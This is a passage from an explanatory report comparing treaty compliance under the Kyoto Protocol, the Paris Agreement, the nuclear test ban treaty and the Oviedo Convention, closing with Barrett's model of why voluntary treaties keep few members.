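Ukraine had not retired any units by the November 2015 deadline. Its registry had lost its connection to the central system that August, after more than a year of war in eastern Ukraine, and its final report was two months late. The reviewers compared Ukraine's emissions with its empty retirement account and concluded that it had exceeded its allowance. The enforcement branch penalised only the reporting failures, saying it could not determine, as a matter of substance, whether Ukraine had broken its target. Ukraine later reconnected the registry and retired the units, and the branch closed the case in September 2017, according to the UNFCCC's *Decision on Resolution of the Question of Implementation* (2017).

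Liechtenstein made the same mistake at the end of the second period (2013 to 2020), and blamed staff changes, a new registry system and poor handovers. This time the branch found a breach of the target, although it knew that Liechtenstein held more than enough units. In the UNFCCC's *Final Decision* (2025), it ordered a deduction of 1.3 times the excess. Because Liechtenstein had retired no units, all its emissions, about 1.56 million tonnes, counted as excess, and the deduction would have been about 2.03 million.

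The enforcement branch ordered the deduction from Liechtenstein's allowance for the "subsequent commitment period", but no such period existed because the parties had never agreed on a third round of targets. The branch then asked the operators of the central system to let Liechtenstein retire its units late, as an exception, and closed the case two weeks after Liechtenstein had done so, according to the UNFCCC's *Decision on Resolution of the Question of Implementation with Respect to Liechtenstein* (2025). The branch ordered Kyoto's main penalty only once, against a country of about 40,000 people that had forgotten to file its units, and the penalty never took effect.

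### How a country could avoid the penalty

Critics had found the weaknesses well before these cases. The IPCC's *Climate Change 2007* (2007), a review of climate research for governments, summarises several of their arguments. The economist Scott Barrett argued in 2003 that a country could postpone the penalty indefinitely. If the example country emitted 500 million tonnes again in the second period, against its reduced allowance of 431 million, it would be 69 million over. At the same rate it would then owe almost 90 million tonnes in the third period. The debt would keep growing, but no date would ever come on which the country had to pay it. (The rate itself was uncertain, because the rules left the figure for later periods to a future amendment.)

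Barrett also pointed out that a country could bargain the penalty away. Governments negotiate each new set of targets, and a country that owes 39 million tonnes can ask for a looser one. If the example country obtained a target of plus 1.8 per cent instead of minus 6 per cent, its next allowance would be 509 million tonnes. After the deduction it would have 470 million, the same as it would have had without a penalty. Other governments might recognise the tactic, but they would also want the country to stay in the treaty, which would give it fairly strong bargaining power.

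The simplest escape was to leave, as Canada did before anyone could count its final emissions against its allowance.

Another problem with the deduction was that it had to come out of a country's next allowance, and Gillenwater noted in 2010 that governments had not negotiated one. They agreed on targets for 2013 to 2020 in the Doha Amendment of 2012. The UNFCCC's *Decision on the Questions of Implementation with Respect to Kazakhstan* (2023) records that the amendment entered into force only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. A country penalised for the first period would therefore have had tonnes deducted from an allowance that did not legally bind it until that second period was ending.

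It is also doubtful whether the penalties were legally binding. Article 18 of the protocol required an amendment for any compliance procedure "entailing binding consequences", and an amendment binds only the countries that accept it. Saudi Arabia proposed one in 2005. The other parties preferred to adopt the rules at once by an ordinary decision. They planned to settle the question of an amendment by the end of 2007 but never adopted one. A government facing a large deduction could have argued that it had not consented to the penalty.

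Suspension from trading avoided most of these problems. The trading rules already required participating countries to have a sound inventory and a working registry, and the operators of the central system could refuse a suspended country's transfers. Suspension could therefore take effect without the country's cooperation and without waiting for another round of targets.

### The case for the defence

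Defenders of the system stress access to trading above all. When the committee began work in 2006, Klaus Töpfer, head of the UN Environment Programme, said that the protocol now had "teeth" and that this would make the carbon markets more credible (IEMA, *Compliance body set up for Kyoto Protocol on reducing greenhouse gases*, 2006). Buyers need to know that a unit stands for a real tonne. A country with a poor inventory might sell units it would later need, so barring it from trading protected other traders as well as punishing the country.

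The cases give this argument some support, since Greece, Romania and Ukraine all repaired their systems within a year of losing access. But public embarrassment may have contributed, and the repairs were cheap compared with cutting emissions, so their speed does not show whether the threat of suspension would have worked in a harder case.

Suspension seems to have worked on countries that wanted to trade but to have had little effect on Kazakhstan, which had less reason to care about trading because it had no target in the first period and never accepted the Doha Amendment. The branch suspended it in June 2019 for several failures, including the lack of a registry. In January 2021 the branch ruled against it again for much the same failures, and reviewers had found that it still had no registry.

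Some defenders also doubted that harsher penalties would help. The IPCC cites the legal scholar Shinya Murase, who considered sanctions highly undesirable while the protocol covered only a third of the world's emissions. A country outside the treaty faces no penalty, so severe penalties give governments a reason to stay out or leave. Others proposed fines or trade sanctions, although trade sanctions might have conflicted with world trade rules. The political scientist Jørgen Wettestad took a middle position, with the committee mostly helping countries and keeping enforcement in reserve as a "hidden" stick.

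This defence is stronger for record-keeping than for emissions. The committee could make a government hire staff, finish a registry and submit its reports, and reliable accounts were worth having. But it never had to make a government emit less than it wanted, and the rules gave the committee little power to do so.

After closing the Liechtenstein case in September 2025, the committee's enforcement branch saw no need for more meetings and recommended that the parties consider the committee's future, "including its possible termination", according to the UNFCCC's *Report on the meeting* (2025).

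### The Paris Agreement's choice

Governments dropped both the negotiated cap and the penalty in the Paris Agreement of 2015. Under Paris, each country sets its own target in a climate plan, known as a nationally determined contribution. It must submit a new plan every five years and report on its progress, but the target itself is not legally binding.

The agreement also has a compliance committee, which works in a manner that is "transparent, non-adversarial and non-punitive", as EnviroNews Nigeria reports. C2ES's *Mobilizing Paris Agreement compliance in the “Era of Implementation* (2026), from an American climate policy organisation, lists what can lead the committee to take up an issue:

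- a country refers itself
- a country fails to submit a plan or a required report, or to take part in the multilateral discussion of its progress
- a country's reports contain significant and persistent inconsistencies
- many countries share the same difficulty

The list does not include missing a target. A government that submits a weak plan on time, fails to meet it and reports the failure accurately has complied with the agreement. The example country would not be in breach for exceeding its limit by 30 million tonnes.

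The committee's first large test was the round of plans due in February 2025. Most countries missed the deadline, and the committee contacted 171 of them. By the end of its meeting that autumn, 65 countries had submitted plans and 63 had written to explain their difficulties, according to the UNFCCC's *A pivotal year for the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement compliance mechanisms* (2025). The committee also consulted directly with four governments, its first such consultations, and brought in representatives of international funds and technology bodies that might help.

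By July 2026 the number of countries without a plan had fallen to 45. C2ES credits the committee with helping 106 countries to submit and concludes that it has increased compliance significantly. That may overstate the committee's effect, because many governments were probably just late, and some would have finished their plans without a letter, particularly with a major climate conference approaching in November 2025. But the letters took few resources, and governments that lacked staff or money had some reason to answer a committee that offered help.

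The committee has made less progress on the quality of reports. In June 2026, more than ten years after governments adopted the Paris Agreement, it was still working out when an inconsistency counts as significant and persistent. Kyoto's reviewers could replace a doubtful figure with a higher one, which left the country with less of its allowance. The Paris committee has no comparable power, and most countries have no fixed allowance to reduce.

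By July 2026, twelve governments had not answered the committee's repeated questions about their missing plans, according to Changemakr Asia's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026). The committee decided to invite them to its September meeting, but it could not penalise any that stayed away.

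## How the nuclear test ban detects a violation

Kyoto's reviewers depended on figures from governments, but the CTBT has its own instruments to detect nuclear explosions from a distance. The treaty provides for a network of 337 facilities, the International Monitoring System, and lists their locations in an annex. The CTBTO, the Vienna organisation that runs the network, had certified 307 of the facilities by the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

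### Four kinds of sensor

| Facility | Main use | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | Underground explosions | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | More detail on underground events | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | Explosions in the sea | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound stations | Explosions in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide stations | Radioactive dust and gas | 80 | 73 |
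| Radionuclide laboratories | Closer analysis of samples | 16 | 14 |

Seismic stations matter most, because a government that wanted to hide a test would probably carry it out underground. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, whereas most earthquakes begin when two blocks of rock slide past each other. An earthquake makes much stronger surface waves than an explosion with the same initial shock, so analysts compare the strength of the surface waves with that of the initial shock. They also estimate the depth, since many earthquakes start tens of kilometres down, far deeper than anyone could place a bomb.

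Hydroacoustic stations record sound in the sea. Eleven stations are enough for the whole world because sound can travel thousands of kilometres through a layer of the deep ocean. Infrasound stations record pressure waves in the air that are too low in pitch for people to hear.

None of these instruments can reliably tell a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size. To do that, the network needs radionuclide stations, which sample the air for radioactive material. The rock around an underground test traps most of the radioactive dust, but xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything, can seep out through cracks. Half of the 80 planned stations are therefore meant to have xenon detectors, and the CTBTO had certified 26 of those 40 systems by the end of 2025. Nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes release the same radioactive forms of xenon, so a detection may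 not come from a test. The CTBTO ran three mobile detectors in Japan in 2025 to learn more about normal xenon levels.

### Who decides that an event was a test

The stations send their measurements to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Waves from an event reach the nearest station first, so the differences in arrival time at several stations show where and when it happened. Software produces a draft list of events, and analysts correct it. In 2025 governments' technical experts approved the output of a machine-learning program, NET-VISA, as the new starting point for the analysts' work.

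Within hours of a suspected nuclear explosion, all signatories receive its location, time, depth and magnitude, according to CTBTO (2026). They can also obtain the raw data. If a station picks up radioactive xenon days later, analysts can run weather models backwards to find out where the air came from.

The data centre can filter out events that look natural, but the treaty's protocol, its technical supplement, leaves states to judge whether a country has carried out a test. CTBTO (2025) describes the network's mission as producing data, which states would use to verify compliance once the treaty is in force.

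This division of labour makes sense because an accusation of nuclear testing can start a diplomatic crisis, and governments were unlikely to give an international secretariat the power to make one. Some governments also have their own satellites and seismic networks and would want to use that evidence. Countries without such systems benefit from the shared data, which make it harder for a powerful country to invent a violation or dismiss a real one.

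The drawback is that states can draw whatever conclusion suits them from the same record. A government that receives a worrying bulletin from the CTBTO in Vienna can do nothing, whereas Kyoto's enforcement branch had to reach a decision on each case. Many governments also lack the people and equipment to analyse the data, although 17 have set up or revived national data centres since the CTBTO began a programme to help them in 2022.

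### North Korea's six tests

The best evidence that the network works comes from North Korea, which never signed the treaty. It declared six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and the network detected all of them, according to the CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*. The yields below are approximate ranges from outside experts, given in kilotons. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT.

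| Date | Magnitude | Estimated yield (kilotons) | Radioactive xenon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | Less than 1 | Found in Canada about two weeks later |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 2 to 7 | None found |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 6 to 16 | Found in Japan about eight weeks later |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 7 to 15 | Nothing conclusive |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 15 to 25 | None found |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 140 to 250 | Traces in South Korea, but nothing conclusive from the network |

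Seismologists estimate the yield from the magnitude. For a well-buried explosion in hard rock, a common rule is

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

For North Korea's 2017 test, a magnitude of 6.1 gives an estimated yield of about 160 kilotons. The US Geological Survey measured the same event at 6.3, which would give about 290 kilotons. A small difference in magnitude therefore produces a large difference in estimated yield. The conversion from magnitude to yield also varies with the type of rock and the depth of the bomb.

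The xenon evidence was patchier. In 2006 a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada, about 7,000 kilometres from the test site, picked up a trace of xenon that weather models could link to North Korea. In 2013 the gas seems to have stayed underground for weeks before leaking out. Analysts in Japan found two forms of xenon that decay at different rates, in proportions that matched an explosion on the date of the test. For the other four tests, including the largest, the network found no conclusive radioactive evidence.

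This hardly mattered for North Korea, which announced its tests. A government that denied testing could say the seismic record showed a chemical explosion, and other countries would struggle to disprove this without xenon. North Korea also used the same test site each time, which made the later tests easier to recognise. The six tests are strong evidence that the network can detect explosions of around a kiloton or more, but weaker evidence that it could prove a secret explosion was nuclear.

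### Small explosions and shielded cavities

Robert Floyd, the head of CTBTO, puts the network's detection threshold at 500 tons of TNT, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, according to the Namibian Broadcasting Corporation (2026). The network can detect much smaller explosions where good stations are nearby, but CTBTO does not promise this everywhere. A CTBTO press release reposted by KNDC, Kazakhstan's national data centre, describes the network's purpose as ensuring "that no nuclear test explosion goes undetected", which is more than the network can guarantee.

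A tester could also weaken the signal by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. Normally the bomb is packed tightly in rock, and the blast crushes and cracks the rock around it. In a big enough cavity, the hot gas spreads out and pushes on the walls more gently, so less of the energy turns into seismic waves. The United States tried this in 1966 with a bomb equivalent to 380 tons of TNT, in a cavity that an earlier test had left in a Mississippi salt dome. The seismic waves were about 70 times weaker than those from a tightly packed bomb of the same yield.

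For small explosions, the strength of the signal is roughly proportional to the yield. A perfect cavity could therefore raise the detection threshold from 500 tons to about 35 kilotons, more than twice the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but this would be extremely difficult in practice. One kiloton needs a cavity about 50 metres across in salt at a depth of around a kilometre. The width grows with the cube root of the yield, so 35 kilotons would need a cavity more than 160 metres across. The tester would have to remove over two million cubic metres of salt without being detected by satellite, and then prevent xenon from leaking out.

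A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2002 that nobody could be confident of hiding a cavity test above one or two kilotons. A skilled violator might still hide a smaller one, particularly a country with salt deposits and experience of underground testing.

### The request for an inspection

Inspectors could look for evidence that the monitoring network does not detect. "The final confirmation must still come from what is found on the ground," CTBTO (2025) said when it announced an inspection exercise. But countries can request an inspection only once the treaty is in force, which it is not yet, so no country has requested one.

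Suppose the treaty is in force and the network records a small seismic event under a mountain range. A neighbouring country suspects a nuclear test. The treaty encourages it to ask first for an explanation, which the suspected country must give within 48 hours, but it may request an inspection immediately. The evidence for an inspection request must come from the network or from technical sources such as satellites, not from spies' reports.

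The request goes to the Executive Council, which has 51 member states and a fixed number of seats for each region. The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* reserves at least a third of each region's seats for states chosen for their nuclear capabilities and for criteria such as the number of monitoring facilities they host. The major nuclear powers would therefore probably have seats most of the time.

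An inspection needs 30 votes in favour, slightly fewer than the 34 (two thirds of all members) needed for most of the Council's important decisions. China had wanted the two-thirds rule for inspections too, and 30 was a late compromise. No country has a veto, but abstentions and absences count against the request, so it fails if 22 members do not vote in favour.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 hours after the request | The head of the organisation informs the suspected country |
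| 72 hours after the organisation asks for an explanation | The suspected country replies |
| 96 hours after the request | The Council votes |
| 6 days after the request | The inspectors arrive in the country |
| 25 days after approval | The inspectors send a progress report |
| 60 days after approval | The inspection ends, unless the Council extends it by up to 70 days |

After the progress report, the inspection continues unless a majority of the Council, at least 26 members, votes to stop it. This is harder for the suspected country to achieve than preventing the inspection at the start, which requires only that 22 members withhold their support.

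Inspectors have to move quickly because the evidence fades. Half of the main form of radioactive xenon decays in just over five days, so after 60 days the amount has fallen by a factor of almost 3,000. Small aftershocks around the blast site also die away. Each party must also act quickly, issuing a visa within 48 hours of an inspector's application.

A country might misuse inspections to harass a rival or look at its military sites. If the Council decides that a request was frivolous or abusive, it can make the requesting country pay for the preparations and suspend its right to ask for inspections.

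### What the inspectors may do

The inspectors may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction. A circle of that area has a radius of about 18 kilometres, so the network has to locate the event fairly precisely. No more than 40 inspectors may be in the country at once, apart from any extra staff for drilling.

Inspectors begin with the quicker and less intrusive methods. They fly over the area, take photographs, measure radioactivity, collect soil and gas samples, and set up instruments to record aftershocks. If the inspection continues after the progress report, they can also use methods such as radar and magnetic surveys to look for a buried cavity or broken rock. Drilling into a suspected blast site could produce the most direct proof, but it needs separate approval from a majority of the Council.

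Rules known as managed access let the inspected country protect secrets unrelated to nuclear testing. Its officials may cover equipment, switch off computers, or restrict an instrument so that it shows only whether certain radioactive substances are present. They may also close off sites of up to 4 square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total, a twentieth of the largest possible search area. If they refuse access to a location, they must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that no test happened there.

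Managed access probably made inspections acceptable to countries with weapons laboratories and military bases. It also gives a country that has broken the treaty some room to hide evidence. The treaty forbids using these rights to conceal a violation, but inspectors kept outside a site may be unable to tell what the country is hiding. They can still take measurements up to the boundary and report that they were refused entry.

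### After a finding

The inspectors report facts but do not rule on whether a country has broken the treaty. The Council reviews their report and considers that question. It can ask the country to correct the problem by a certain date, and it can refer the case to the Conference, where every party has a vote.

Under Article V, the Conference can suspend a country's rights under the treaty if the country ignores a request to correct the problem, but it cannot expel a member. It can also recommend that parties take collective measures that international law allows, such as economic sanctions, or refer the case to the United Nations. In an emergency, the Council can make that referral itself.

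The CTBT sets no automatic penalty for a violation. Governments would have to agree on a response after the event, and each could decide whether to follow a recommendation. Kyoto's rules, by contrast, fixed the deduction for exceeding an emissions allowance in advance, although it proved hard to enforce. The UN Security Council can impose binding sanctions, as it did on North Korea after the 2006 test. But the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto them, so a binding penalty against any of these five is very unlikely.

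### The rehearsal in Namibia

The CTBTO practises inspections but cannot yet carry out real ones. It held large exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, and a third in Namibia's Erongo region from 10 October to 20 November 2026. About 250 experts took part in the Namibian exercise, and the organisers brought in some 150 tonnes of equipment by sea and air, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). The inspectors had a temporary base in the coastal town of Swakopmund.

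The exercise's search area covered about 900 square kilometres, close to the legal maximum, according to Hartman (2026) in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*. The headline figure is in Namibian dollars, very roughly US$9 million. In the original plan, *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)*, Summers and Bramnik expected only about 200 participants and described a support centre in Vienna for the field team.

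Floyd explained the set-up to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026). Experts wrote a scenario and planted physical evidence in the desert, but used no nuclear material. One group played the inspectors, another the inspected country, and others the countries that had asked for the inspection. Russian experts took part, although Russia had withdrawn its ratification of the treaty in 2023.

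An exercise like this can reveal slow procedures and faulty equipment, and the role-playing probably gives inspectors useful practice in dealing with obstructive officials. It cannot show how a nuclear power with a real secret would behave. Namibia wanted the inspectors to come, and sending them did not require 30 votes.

### The dispute over zero yield

The CTBT does not define "nuclear explosion", but the five nuclear powers with vetoes at the United Nations all understand it to ban any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, in which each splitting atom causes at least one more to split. This standard is known as "zero yield". This account comes from *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the head of the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for the treaty.

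The zero-yield limit allows subcritical experiments, in which scientists compress plutonium with chemical explosives but stop short of a self-sustaining reaction. They do this to study how the material in existing weapons behaves. Some nuclear powers had hoped to keep the right to conduct very small nuclear tests, but gave this up during the negotiations. Setting the limit at zero avoided a long argument about what size of test to allow, but zero is also the hardest limit to check. A nuclear test with the energy of one kilogram of TNT would break the rule, yet be 500,000 times smaller than the explosions that CTBTO promises to detect.

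American officials have said since 2019 that Russia has probably carried out tests that break the zero-yield standard. In early 2026 the United States also accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site. Lederer reports that both countries deny testing.

According to the Arms Control Association, data from the network and from other civilian networks neither confirm nor rule out the accusation against China over the seismic event at Lop Nur. When an event is that weak, seismologists may be unable to tell whether it was a nuclear explosion, a chemical explosion or a small earthquake. The association has an interest in defending the treaty, which makes its admission that very small tests could escape detection more convincing.

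Other supporters have been less careful. IPPNW wrote in September 2026 that all the signatories were complying with the treaty, but nobody outside the governments concerned can rule out very small tests. The association's wording, that no state is "openly violating" the treaty, is safer.

Inspectors arriving soon after the event might have settled the question by looking for xenon, fresh damage and aftershocks. By 2026 the xenon would have decayed completely, though longer-lived radioactive material could still be in the rock. China does not have to let inspectors in until the treaty is in force.

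How much the gap matters depends on what a country could learn from such small tests. Critics of the treaty argue that a country could improve its weapons by cheating while others obey the treaty. Defenders reply that a test small enough to hide would reveal little about whether a powerful new design works, and that a country without testing experience would struggle to carry one out. The defenders seem right about major new weapons, but the gap still carries some risk because an experienced nuclear power might learn something useful about the safety or reliability of its existing designs.

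Governments could narrow this gap without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. According to the Arms Control Association, Jill Hruby, then head of the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, suggested in 2023 that the United States, Russia and China observe one another's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors. A detector next to an experiment could show whether a chain reaction had taken place, which a seismometer in another country cannot do. Campaigners had proposed similar measures in 2005, but some governments dismissed them as premature. Such visits would help only with experiments that the host declares, and would not reveal a secret test in another tunnel.

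### Running the system without a treaty in force

The CTBTO can operate before the treaty enters into force because the signatories set up a preparatory commission on 19 November 1996. The treaty requires the monitoring system to be ready on the day it enters into force, so the commission builds the stations, tests them by running them, and passes the data to governments. This is officially called "provisional operation", and it has lasted for most of the treaty's thirty years.

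The arrangement works well. China, for example, hosts an infrasound station that the CTBTO certified in 2025. Governments also have civilian reasons to cooperate, since the same instruments can speed up tsunami warnings. Cuba and Peru signed tsunami warning agreements in 2025, bringing the total to 22 countries.

The monitoring network's legal basis is weak. Of the 89 countries that host facilities, only 50 have signed an agreement with the CTBTO about them, and 42 of those agreements are in force. In August 2019, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data after a deadly explosion at a missile test site on the White Sea. Russia's deputy foreign minister said that sending data was voluntary. That was a reasonable reading of the law because the treaty is not in force, and it means that a country can switch off its stations when others most want the data.

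The equipment is also getting old. The CTBTO worked on 62 replacement or renovation projects in 2025 and was preparing to repair an undersea cable at Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. Host countries have to pay for the upkeep of auxiliary seismic stations, and some poorer countries cannot afford it. Two such stations in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan came back into operation in 2025, under a programme that the European Union and several governments support.

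The 2025 budget was US$81.5 million plus €57.8 million, and governments allowed no increase in the total for 2026. The signatories share the cost using the United Nations' scale for its own budget. By the end of 2025, CTBTO had collected only about 84 per cent of that year's contributions, compared with about 94 per cent a year earlier. CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025) lists the United States among 20 countries that had paid only part of their share. CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists 95 countries that had paid their 2026 contribution in full by 23 August and another 27, including China and Russia, that had paid part. The United States is on neither list.

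The United States has fallen behind on its payments before. In May 2007 it lost its vote in the CTBTO after running up a debt of $38 million, and officials in Vienna worried that other countries would follow its example, according to The Washington Times (2007). The CTBTO has few other ways to make a member pay, and losing a vote is a mild punishment for a country whose money the organisation needs.

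Some American critics want the United States to stop paying altogether. An article published by the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, put the American contribution at $29 million a year and objected that an "interim" body had lasted nearly three decades. It added that the United States already pays for the monitoring stations on its own territory. The complaint about the interim body is fair, though the body has lasted this long partly because the United States has not ratified the treaty. The argument about money leaves out what the United States gets from stations elsewhere, including some inside Russia and China. American intelligence may well detect things that the network misses, but other governments cannot check its findings, as the accusation about Lop Nur has shown.

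## Which countries must join, and what a refusal does

The CTBT cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and this rule has kept it out of force for thirty years. The Oviedo Convention and the Kyoto Protocol set easier conditions for entry into force.

| | Oviedo Convention | Kyoto Protocol | CTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition for entry into force | Five ratifications, at least four from Council of Europe members | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide | Ratification by 44 named states |
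| Completed | April 1997 | December 1997 | September 1996 |
| In force | December 1999 | February 2005 | Not yet |
| Membership | 31 parties (November 2025) | 192 parties | 179 ratifications, including 35 of the 44 |
| Notable absentees | Britain, Germany | United States, Canada | United States, China, Russia, India |

### How each rule worked out

The Oviedo Convention took only 32 months to enter into force. The first five countries to ratify were Slovakia, San Marino, Greece, Slovenia and Denmark, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025). Together they had fewer than 25 million people. These countries lost little by starting with so few members, because most of the convention's rules protect a country's own patients whether or not its neighbours adopt them.

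To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It gained the parties easily, and Iceland became the 55th in May 2002. The emissions condition was harder to meet because the United States, which had produced 36 per cent, rejected the protocol under President George W. Bush in March 2001. Russia had produced 17 of the remaining 64 per cent, so the protocol could not take effect without it. Japan, with 8.5 per cent, could also block the protocol if Australia stayed out, as Australia did until 2007.

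These countries used their position. According to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), Canada and Japan would not ratify without generous accounting for "sinks", the forests and soils that absorb carbon. Russia had no cuts to make, because its emissions had fallen far below its target, but it held out until 2004. That May, the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO), and President Putin said this would help Moscow's attitude to Kyoto. Russia ratified in November, and the protocol entered into force ninety days later.

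The 44 states that must ratify the CTBT before it can take effect all took part in the 1996 negotiations, according to Daily Pakistan's *Thailand ratifies comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty*. Islands Business' *Tonga ratifies global nuclear test ban treaty in Pacific milestone* lists nine whose ratification is still missing: the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Egypt and Iran. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed the treaty.

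Britain, China and Russia wanted a rule that would cover India, Pakistan and Israel, because they did not want to give up testing while those three could still test. India objected that the treaty set no timetable for nuclear disarmament, and it resented a clause that put pressure on it to join. It blocked agreement in Geneva and then voted against the treaty in New York, where 158 states voted in favour and only Bhutan and Libya joined India in voting against. According to IPPNW, critics warned in the summer of 1996 that the 44-state rule would endanger the treaty.

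Any of the 44 countries whose ratification is required can keep the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) from entering into force. In some countries, a minority of one legislative chamber can block ratification. In the United States, 34 of 100 senators are enough. President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but he lacked the votes and turned to an arms treaty with Russia instead. President Biden supported the CTBT but never pushed the Senate to reconsider it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Some of the nine required countries that have not ratified are also waiting for one another, as Pakistan is for India.

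States that have ratified the CTBT can hold conferences on how to speed up its entry into force, but they cannot waive the condition for it. The drafters could have allowed waivers, as the 1967 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America did. That treaty also set demanding conditions, but each state could waive them for itself, so it could take effect among willing states. A waiver might not have satisfied China or Russia in 1996, but the countries that ratified would at least have had a treaty in force, with inspections on one another's territory.

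### Staying out, or joining with exceptions

The Council of Europe has 46 member states. By November 2025, 31 had ratified the Oviedo Convention, most recently Armenia. Six had signed without ratifying: Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and Ukraine. Nine had never signed, including Britain, Germany and Austria.

Britain found the convention too strict because Article 18 forbids creating embryos for research, which British law has allowed under licence since 1990. Many Germans thought it was too lax, above all because Article 17 allows some research on people who cannot consent and will not benefit from it. The Nazi medical experiments had made this an especially sensitive subject. The convention lets parties keep stricter rules, so Germany could have joined without changing its law, including its ban on research that harms embryos. But critics feared that joining would endorse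 the lower standard and make German law harder to defend.

Britain might have joined with a reservation for its existing embryo law. Article 36 rules out reservations of a general character, and several countries have used it for rather narrow exceptions:

- Denmark, Norway and Croatia allow a child to donate bone marrow to a parent, whereas the convention allows a child to donate only to a brother or sister.
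- Turkey bans such donations by people who cannot consent, so it opted out of the provision that permits them.
- Armenia lets parents who have three children of the same sex choose the sex of the next.
- Switzerland let doctors in some cantons decide for patients without a legal representative until a new federal law took effect.

A reservation to the Oviedo Convention protects only laws already in force. In 2015 Britain legalised mitochondrial donation, in which a child inherits a small amount of DNA from a second woman. Article 13 arguably forbids this, and a reservation made in the 1990s could not have covered it. A country that expects its science to move quickly therefore has a reason not to join. Kyoto allowed no reservations, and neither does the main text of the CTBT. Denmark's rule on bone marrow hardly affects other countries, but an exception for one country's tests or emissions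 would have harmed all the others.

The convention's geographical reach is also limited. The Council of Europe's chart lists six non-members, including the United States, Canada and Japan, and none has signed. China, where a scientist produced the first gene-edited children, would need an invitation to join.

### The worldwide cloning treaty that failed

The United Nations once tried and failed to write a global bioethics treaty. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a ban on reproductive cloning, the creation of a cloned baby. Almost every government agreed that nobody should do this.

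The proposed treaty against human cloning failed because countries disagreed about cloning embryos for research, without implanting them. Belgium, Britain and others wanted to ban cloned babies and let each country decide whether to allow the research, which they hoped would lead to treatments. Costa Rica, the United States and dozens of other countries wanted to ban both. They argued that a narrower treaty would approve creating and destroying embryos, and that once laboratories were full of cloned embryos, somebody would implant one.

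In November 2003 the UN's legal committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone discussion of a human cloning treaty for two years, and the General Assembly then cut the delay to one year. A year later the two sides gave up on a treaty. On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are "incompatible with human dignity", which each side could interpret in its own way. Britain voted against it and said its research would continue.

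Neither side got a binding rule, even against cloning babies, which both wanted to ban. Supporters of the broad ban had treated a narrow treaty as worse than none. Their position was consistent with their view of embryos, but it left the ban on cloned babies to national laws and the European protocol of 1998.

### Why only four countries in a hundred would stay

Even when governments want the same thing, each usually prefers that the others pay for it. Scott Barrett, who criticized Kyoto's penalty, worked out the consequences with a simple model in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1997). The model assumes that all countries are alike and that nobody can force a country to join a treaty or stay in it.

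Suppose each of 100 countries can make one unit of effort, such as cutting its pollution by a fixed amount. The effort places a burden of 3.5 on the country that makes it and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of 1. A country acting alone would lose 2.5. If all 100 made the effort, each would gain 100 − 3.5 = 96.5.

The members of a treaty decide jointly whether to make the effort. If k members make it, each gets k − 3.5, so they benefit only when k is at least 4.

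| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (they make no effort, since it would leave each with −0.5) | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 96.5 | No outsiders |

If one of four members leaves, the other three stop their efforts and the gain to the country that leaves falls from 0.5 to 0, so it has a reason to stay. If one of five leaves, the other four continue and its gain rises from 1.5 to 4. A country leaving a treaty of all 100 would also benefit, with its gain rising from 96.5 to 99. Countries would therefore keep leaving until four remained. The world would then gain 386 in total, about 4 per cent of the 9,650 it would gain if all 100 stayed.

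Harsher punishment doesn't solve the problem, because the members have to be willing to carry it out. Suppose all 100 countries have joined, and one cheats for a year and then resumes its effort. The other 99 are meant to punish it by stopping their own efforts for a year. Each of them would then get only 1 that year, from the repentant country's effort, but would get 96.5 if they all forgave it. They would forgive it, and a government that foresaw this would have little to fear from cheating. With only four countries, each of the other three would get 0.5 by forgiving and 1 by punishing, so the threat would be credible.

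The number four depends on the cost. If the effort cost 99.5, a treaty of all 100 countries would hold, because if any one left, the effort would no longer be worthwhile for the rest. But each country would gain only 0.5. Barrett concludes that voluntary treaties can keep every country in only when there is little to gain from cooperating. He also argues that preventing cheating is the smaller problem, because a threat strong enough to stop a country from leaving is also strong enough to stop it from cheating.

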